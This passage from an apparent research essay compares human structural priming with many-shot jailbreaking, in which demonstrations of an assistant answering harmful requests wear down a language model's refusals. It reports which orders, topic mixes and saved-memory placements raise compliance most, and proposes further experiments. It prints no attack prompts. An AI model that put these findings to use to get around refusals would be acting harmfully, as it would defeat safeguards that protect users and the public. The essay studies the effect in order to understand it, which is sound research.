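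Dierking and colleagues counted an instruction as successful only if the requested answer became the more probable one, so the gradual decline in success with heavy training may not mean that the model became less responsive. Suppose an instruction always adds 4 to the log-odds of the requested answer. It succeeds if the answer starts at −2 and fails if it starts at −6, although the model responds equally in both cases. The decline could therefore have occurred because the answer's starting log-odds kept falling after the default choice was already nearly unanimous.

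A further experiment makes it less likely that a lower starting level explains all the failures. In most of them, the model could not identify which answer matched the requested view. When the researchers trained it only to recognise the matching answers, it regained much of its ability to follow instructions while mostly keeping its new default. If the lower starting level had caused all the failures, the default should have changed back too.

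In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared base models with assistant versions on tasks that use examples instead of instructions, such as predicting a person's opinions from that person's earlier answers. Accuracy was significantly lower after assistant training in 35 of 76 comparisons and higher in 7. On ordinary tests of ability, it was lower in only 2 of 24. One cause they suggest is that training creates priors too strong for the examples to override. This, too, could mean that only the starting level changed.

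Neither experiment involved refusals, but they suggest that the amount of training matters. Arora and colleagues similarly speculated that assistant training left harmful behaviour as easy to learn as before because developers had used so little computation for it compared with the original training. If so, their result may apply better to earlier, lighter training than to current models.

### The resistant model

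Among publicly available models, GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best candidate for low responsiveness. Its starting level was not unusually low in Dai and Patel's test. Without demonstrations, it complied with 10.3% of the requests and OLMo with 15.7%, a difference of 0.48 in log-odds. Under the toy error rule, about one example would make up that difference, but harmful demonstrations raised OLMo's compliance rate and hardly changed GPT-OSS-20B's.

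However, the starting level for some requests could be much lower than the average. GPT-OSS-20B might answer a tenth of the requests every time and almost never answer the others. How low the starting probability for those others would have to be depends on the shape of the curve. If every demonstration added 0.5 to the log-odds, they would have to start below −64 to remain negative after 128 demonstrations, which is hardly believable. In the evidence formula with g = 1 and a = 0.5, 128 demonstrations add only 11.3, so a start of −12, or a probability of about 0.0006%, would be low enough.

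The compliance rates therefore don't show whether GPT-OSS-20B ignores harmful demonstrations or responds to them from a very low starting point, but changes in its log-odds of complying with each request could.

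## How distance and similarity change the effect

In people, how long a prime keeps its influence depends on what it shares with the target. A shared verb strengthens priming, but this lexical boost soon fades, while priming from sentence structure alone lasts much longer. The best-known evidence comes from *Syntactic priming persists while the lexical boost decays* (2008), by Robert Hartsuiker and colleagues. Their first two experiments, in written and spoken dialogue, showed ordinary priming and a lexical boost. The other two varied the number of sentences between prime and target, and only the ordinary priming persisted when sentences came between them. *Structural Priming Treatment in Aphasia* reports that the boost began to decay after two intervening sentences.

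If refusals erode the way priming accumulates in people, demonstrations on the same topic as the test request should have a stronger but shorter-lived effect than demonstrations on other topics.

### Structural priming over longer gaps

Bock and Griffin (2000), in *The Persistence of Structural Priming*, measured how priming changes with distance when prime and target share no content words. They told students they were taking a memory test. The students heard sentences and repeated them aloud, described pictures, and said whether each item had appeared before. Unrelated sentences such as "The books were expensive" separated some primes from their target pictures.

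The first experiment used data from 72 students and gaps of up to two sentences. The second used data from 144 students and gaps of up to ten sentences. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, students used a structure after a prime of the same kind than after one of the opposite kind.

| Sentences in between | Approximate delay | Sentences about giving | Actives and passives |
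|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: none | 9 seconds | 5 | 6 |
| Experiment 1: one | 15 seconds | 12 | 4 |
| Experiment 1: two | 21 seconds | 14 | 0 |
| Experiment 2: none | 8 seconds | 12 | 16 |
| Experiment 2: four | 33 seconds | 7 | −5 |
| Experiment 2: ten | 72 seconds | 10 | 5 |

Priming of sentences about giving does not decline steadily as the number of intervening sentences grows. Priming of actives and passives is more erratic. After four intervening sentences, students used the passive slightly less often after a passive than after an active, but after ten, there was some priming again. A real effect is unlikely to disappear and return like this, so at least some of the variation is probably noise.

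These results rule out the rapid fading that psychologists find in word association, where a single unrelated word removes between 30% and almost all of the effect. The evidence against slower decay is weaker. Averaged over both kinds of sentence, the effect in the second experiment fell from 14 points with no gap to about 7.5 after ten sentences. Chance could just produce a drop of that size in an experiment this large. Chang, Dell and Bock's error-driven network predicts no drop. In the memory model of Reitter and colleagues, the contribution of a single exposure falls by about two thirds between 8 and 72 seconds. The observed drop lies between the two predictions and doesn't exclude either.

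### The rapid decay in writing

An earlier experiment found much faster decay. In *Syntactic priming in written production* (1999), Branigan, Pickering and Cleland asked people to complete sentence fragments in writing. Priming was strong when the target fragment came right after the prime. With one unrelated fragment in between, only a weak, statistically non-significant tendency remained, and with four it was gone.

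To find the cause, Branigan, Pickering and colleagues (2000), in *Syntactic priming in spoken production*, repeated the task aloud with 60 people in three groups. One group got the target fragment straight after the prime, another completed an unrelated fragment in between, and the third saw only a line of asterisks for the same eight seconds. Priming was 21.5 percentage points with no gap, 17 after the unrelated fragment and 19.5 after the silent delay. These differences were not significant. The researchers concluded that priming fades quickly only in writing, perhaps because writing is slower and takes more effort.

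Writing can't be the whole explanation, because Hartsuiker and colleagues later found lasting priming in written dialogue too. Much of what faded in 1999 may also have been the lexical boost, the extra priming that occurs when prime and target share a verb. In the example from that experiment, "The woman sent the insurance claim" comes before "The fan sent". In Pickering and Branigan's very similar written task, priming was only about a quarter as large when the verbs differed. If one unrelated fragment removed the boost, the remaining priming would have been easy to miss.

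The spoken experiment doesn't fit this explanation well, because its example also repeats the verb ("gives") but priming hardly fell. Either the boost from repeating the verb lasted through one intervening sentence, or speech produces more of the priming that doesn't depend on the verb. A condition with different verbs could have distinguished these possibilities, but neither experiment included one.

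### How long the lexical boost lasts

In most experiments that compare the same word with a different one, the boost from repeating the word is brief. Branigan and McLean tested children aged three and four with a picture-matching game. The children used more passives after hearing a passive, especially when the verb was the same. After two intervening sentences, the extra gain from the repeated verb disappeared, but the basic effect persisted.

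Researchers at the University of Dundee suspected that the boost lasted longer than the usual method could detect. In earlier studies, the "different" verbs often had similar meanings, such as "give" and "hand", so the comparison condition may have had a small boost too. The same verbs also recurred often within a session, which could have blurred the memory of any one prime. The researchers therefore used phrases such as "the underlined cat" and "the cat that is underlined", with clearly different nouns that never recurred across items.

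The first results in *The decay of the lexical boost* supported the usual finding. With two unrelated phrases between prime and target, 56 people showed structural priming but no extra effect from a repeated noun. In another experiment with 48 people, priming without a repeated noun was weaker after two phrases than with no gap, so the effect of structure alone can also fade.

Later in 2022, the group presented a different result in *The lexical boost persists across intervening utterances with sufficient priming input*. Two unrelated phrases again came before every target. One experiment used a single prime and the other used two, with 56 participants in each. The table shows how much more often people put the adjective before the noun after a prime of that form than after one of the other form, with the same difference in log-odds in brackets.

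| | Repeated noun | Different noun |
|---|---|---|
| One prime | 16 points (1.0) | 17 points (1.1) |
| Two primes | 27 points (2.4) | 17 points (1.3) |

With one prime, repeating the noun made no difference. With two, it added 10 points, so the boost appeared after a gap that had seemed to erase it. The researchers suggest that the boost needs more input to last, rather than that it fades faster. A speaker knows thousands of links between particular words and structures but only a few competing structures, so intervening sentences interfere more with a link between one noun and one structure.

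This result comes from a conference poster, and the number of primes varied between experiments rather than within one. Other studies give it some support. Tooley mentions two earlier ones in which the boost lasted for a few sentences, and *Structural Priming Treatment in Aphasia* mentions recent work, including some that recorded brain activity, that detected effects of shared words after several fillers. Supporters of the result argue that one learning mechanism could produce both the boost and ordinary priming. Tooley's own reading experiments favour a separate, short-lived mechanism for the boost, but they used one prime at a time.

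The two-prime result may be more relevant to refusals, because the contexts that wear refusals down contain many demonstrations. If several similar primes can make the boost last, the rapid fading after a single prime is a poor guide to the effect of many similar demonstrations.

### Which shared words matter to people

Psycholinguists also disagree about which words produce the boost. Pickering and Branigan's network links these structures only to verbs, so a repeated noun should not strengthen priming. Chang, Dell and Bock attributed the boost to memory for the prime's wording, in which case any repeated content word could remind a speaker of the earlier sentence and its structure.

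Scheepers, Raffray and Myachykov (2017), in *The lexical boost effect is not diagnostic of lexically-specific syntactic representations*, found that repeating the noun for the giver or the recipient strengthened priming about as much as repeating the verb did. Repeating the noun for the object given had a smaller effect. Participants read aloud a sentence such as "The cardinal gave the envelope to the jury". They then saw three nouns and a verb in random positions and built a sentence from them, starting with the coloured word. In two further experiments, priming grew with the number of shared content words, whichever words they were.

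In contrast, Carminati, van Gompel and Wakeford (2019), in *An investigation into the lexical boost with nonhead nouns*, found that repeating a noun had no detectable effect on priming across five experiments. Priming occurred in all five and was stronger when the verb was repeated. Carminati and colleagues suggest that the word-array task encourages people to consult the prime. Someone who has to make sense of four scattered words, and recognises one from the last sentence, may use that sentence as a template. People have less need of a template when a picture already shows who did what.

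That criticism is plausible, but the type of task can't be the only reason for the disagreement, because Carminati and colleagues used a word array in their fifth experiment and still found no boost from nouns. The effect of nouns remains uncertain, although the verb's effect is well established.

Other kinds of similarity may also matter. Carminati and colleagues describe a 2009 study of telephone conversations by Neal Snider, in which priming was stronger the more two sentences about giving had in common, such as the type of verb or whether the recipient was a pronoun. This similarity varies by degree, so it resembles the overlap between two requests more closely than a repeated verb does. But closely connected sentences in a conversation tend to resemble each other anyway, and Carminati and colleagues warn that this can look like priming.

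Researchers agree much more about function words, such as "to" and "the". In a 1989 experiment, Kathryn Bock compared primes that contained "to" with primes that contained "for". People were equally likely to produce a sentence with "to" after either kind. The sentence structure carried over, and repeating the preposition did not strengthen the effect.

### Which shared words matter to language models

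Shared function words have a large effect on priming in language models. Jumelet and colleagues tested sets of 15,000 pairs of prime and target sentences about giving. In one set, the two sentences had no words in common, not even "the". In others, they shared nouns, verbs, prepositions or determiners (words such as "the" and "a"). Every kind of overlap made priming stronger and more even between the two structures.

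The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each factor contributed to priming. Shared words were the strongest predictor, ahead of similarity in meaning and how surprising the prime was. Shared verbs, prepositions and determiners had the most influence. The importance of verbs matches the findings on people, but the importance of prepositions contradicts them. Together, the factors explained about a quarter of the variation in priming.

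To see where the gains came from, Jumelet and colleagues also measured priming word by word. When the sentences shared nouns, the repeated nouns became more probable but the other words did not change in probability. Simple copying would produce this pattern, so it hardly counts as structural priming. A shared verb had a broader effect. After a double-object prime with the same verb, the model gave a higher probability to a person as the next noun, so it had learned something about which roles follow that verb.

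The effect of prepositions may also be partly copying. The word "to" marks the prepositional form, so a model that has just read "to" and tends to repeat it will appear to favour that structure. People seem to reuse the structure whether or not the preposition recurs. A language model and a person can therefore get similar priming scores for different reasons, and a score from sentences that share words overstates how much structure the model has carried over.

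Something similar could happen with refusals. Two exchanges on different topics may still share a layout, a stock opening or a writing style, and models may respond to these small similarities more than research on people would suggest. Dai and Patel found that some models copied an opening phrase while still refusing, so shared wording can influence how a model phrases its answer without changing whether it complies.

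Jumelet and colleagues placed every prime directly before its target, so their experiment did not measure how long each kind of overlap keeps its effect. In GPT-2 Large, distance between prime and target weakened priming most for sentences about giving, the same sentences for which it weakened priming least in Bock and Griffin's students.

### The order of demonstrations

Dai and Patel tested distance directly in their experiments on refusals. They always used 32 demonstrations with harmful requests and 32 with ordinary ones, and changed only the order. The harmful ones came first, last, between two blocks of ordinary ones, in alternation with them, or at random positions.

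Compliance was highest when the harmful demonstrations came last, just before the test request. Compared with placing them first, this raised the compliance rate by about 35 percentage points in Gemma-4-31B, 19 in Llama-3.1-8B and 13 in OLMo-3.1-32B. Alternating and random orders gave intermediate results. Placing the harmful demonstrations in the middle gave almost the same compliance rate as placing them first, although it brought them 16 exchanges closer to the test. In GPT-OSS-20B, order changed compliance by at most one or two points.

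Simple counting can't explain this, because all five orders have the same totals. Neither can the evidence formula of Bigelow and colleagues, which includes the number of examples but not their positions.

A fixed learning rate does imply a recency effect. Each exchange would replace a fixed share r of the model's estimate, with harmful demonstrations moving it towards compliance and ordinary ones towards refusal. The table shows how much weight the 32 harmful demonstrations would have in the final estimate. The figures for counting leave out the prior.

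| Rule | Harmful first | Harmful in the middle | Alternating | Harmful last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Fixed rate, r = 0.02 | 25% | 34% | 36% | 48% |
| Fixed rate, r = 0.1 | 3% | 18% | 47% | 97% |
| Fixed rate, r = 0.2 | 0.1% | 3% | 44% | 99.9% |

Dai and Patel's results have the same order as the last row, with the first and middle positions close together, the alternating order well above them and the last position highest. But at that rate, the last dozen exchanges would carry 93% of the weight, and moving the harmful demonstrations from first to last would raise their influence from almost none to almost complete. The actual differences were 13 to 35 points. The comparison is rough because weight in an estimate is not a compliance rate, but one fixed rate doesn't easily explain both the order of the results and the size of the differences. A lasting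 influence from every demonstration, plus extra influence from the nearest ones, would fit better.

On the error-driven view, answers to ordinary requests should cause almost no error, so they should not undo what the model learned from the harmful demonstrations. The view can therefore explain the order effect only with an added assumption, such as forgetting or a pull towards refusal from the ordinary exchanges.

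The evidence view can explain it if the model allows for the conversation to change. When a conversation has returned to ordinary requests, the earlier harmful exchanges are weaker evidence about what the assistant will do next. This would also explain why the first and middle positions gave such similar results. Sixteen ordinary exchanges may be enough to suggest that the earlier phase is over, in which case another sixteen would add little.

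The copying view can explain the effect of distance only if attention heads also favour nearby text. Competition for attention can't explain it alone, because unrelated text takes the same share of attention whether it comes before or after the demonstration. The copying view doesn't predict how strong the preference for nearby text should be.

Results with other proportions complicate all of these explanations. Harmful demonstrations still had more effect when they came last than when they came first. But when only a quarter of the demonstrations were harmful, Llama complied with 19.7% of the test requests if the harmful ones came first and 15.8% to 16.7% if they were alternated or scattered. Recency alone would predict more compliance when they were spread out. Dai and Patel suggest that a few harmful examples have less effect when ordinary ones surround them, which would mean that a block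 of harmful examples has more effect than the same examples spread out.

The order effect also matters for interpreting the experiments that added ordinary demonstrations. These always came before the harmful ones, which stayed next to the test request, so greater distance can't explain why compliance fell in Llama and Gemma. In OLMo, the ordinary demonstrations had no detectable effect, possibly because they came first, where demonstrations have the least influence. They might have lowered compliance if they had come last.

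The recency effect in these models is stronger than any in the comparable research on people, where Kaschak's group found none within a session. In this respect, the erosion of refusals looks more like the short-lived lexical boost than like cumulative priming. That would make sense if the harmful demonstrations work partly because they resemble the test request, which is also harmful. But Dai and Patel did not vary how closely the demonstrations matched the request, so their experiment can't show whether the effect of similarity is what fades.

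### Transfer to other topics

In a priming experiment, the verb can change between prime and target while the structure stays the same. The nearest equivalent for refusals is a change of topic between the demonstrations and the request that follows. Anil and colleagues (2024) found that demonstrations on one narrow topic transferred poorly to requests about another, while demonstrations on varied topics transferred well.

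The first half of this resembles a large boost on top of a small basic effect. In Mahowald and colleagues' averages, the effect in people falls to a little under half its size in log-odds when the words change. The models' poor transfer suggests that their effect fell further, though log-probabilities of whole answers are not directly comparable with choices between two structures.

The second half, the effect of variety, has no obvious counterpart in the lexical boost, because the boost depends on what one prime shares with one target, while variety is a property of the whole set of demonstrations. The evidence view explains this effect most naturally. An assistant that answers harmful requests on a single topic may have an unusual policy on that topic, or the topic may be less sensitive than it seems. If the assistant answers them on many topics, the simplest conclusion is that it rarely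 refuses.

Copying could also explain these results. A varied set is more likely to include an exchange that resembles the test request, and that exchange could produce most of the effect. Researchers could test the two explanations by removing the closest match from a varied set. If the examples work as evidence that the assistant rarely refuses, compliance should hardly change, because the remaining examples still provide that evidence. If the effect comes mainly from copying the closest match, most of it should disappear.

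### Distance and similarity together

The most informative experiment would vary both similarity and distance, as Hartsuiker and colleagues did with people. No experiment on language models seems to have done this. Jumelet and colleagues varied the shared words but kept the distance fixed. Dai and Patel changed the order but drew all the harmful demonstrations from one pool.

The experiment matters because a simple account of attention predicts the opposite of what happens in people, where the advantage of a shared word usually fades before the rest of the priming effect. In the example with match scores of 5 and 10, the better match's advantage grew from less than twofold among 100 other tokens to almost fiftyfold among 10,000. If attention works this way during erosion, the relative advantage of a shared topic should grow with distance.

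The prediction could fail if the attention heads that match topics attend mainly to recent text, because the effect of similarity would then fade with distance, as it does in people, though for a different reason. The Dundee group's explanation of the lexical boost also relies on competition, but there, competition weakens the link to a particular word more than it weakens the structure.

A suitable experiment would have four main conditions. The demonstrations would be on the same topic as the test request or a different one, and would come directly before it or be separated from it by a long stretch of neutral text. Each condition would also need a control with the neutral text but no demonstrations, because length alone can change refusal rates, as Hadeliya and colleagues found. Neutral text would be better filler than ordinary exchanges, since answered questions may themselves affect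 refusals. Researchers would have to compare the conditions in log-odds, because the compliance rate could stay near zero in three of the four and hide a large effect of similarity.

The experiment would also have to vary the number of demonstrations. The Dundee results suggest that, in people, the effect of similarity can disappear over a gap after one prime but persist after two. An experiment that used only one number of demonstrations could find either pattern and miss the change between them.

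### Between conversations

The comparison with people fails when a conversation ends, because people carry the effect of what they have heard into the next one and a language model does not. Kaschak's group reported in 2011 that people who acquired a preference from a one-sided block of sentences still had it a week later, and the children in Branigan and Messenger's study used more passives in their second session than in their first.

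Priming doesn't always last that long. *Comprehension priming in Chinese EFL learners’ reflexive pronoun interpretation* reports that, in learners of English as a foreign language (EFL), the effect of 15 primes lasted through the session but was gone after a week. The paper attributes the loss to the small number of primes. That is a weak explanation on its own, because the paper also mentions an experiment in which 18 primes were enough for an effect a week later, in a similar group of learners but with a different structure. Results from studies of children are also mixed, with effects after a week or even a month in some and none after a week in another.

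A language model can attend to the exact wording of every earlier exchange while its context lasts. If its weights are fixed, it retains nothing afterwards, so demonstrations in one conversation have no effect on a new one. Patients with amnesia are close to the opposite case, since they show priming from sentences they can't remember.

The influence can return if software stores text from one conversation and loads it into another, as some chat assistants do with saved notes or past chats. The effect then depends on where the software places the text in the new context, not on the text's age. For example, the software could place an exchange from last month directly before the user's request and one from earlier the same day much further back.

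The form of the stored text may matter as much as its position. A saved note usually summarises what happened instead of repeating it. Li and colleagues found that a summary of coin flips could have more or less influence than the full list. A brief note that the assistant had helped with something could likewise affect later refusals more or less than the original exchange would. Priming research offers little guidance here, because participants retain the effects of the sentences they heard and do not receive a written summary before the next session.
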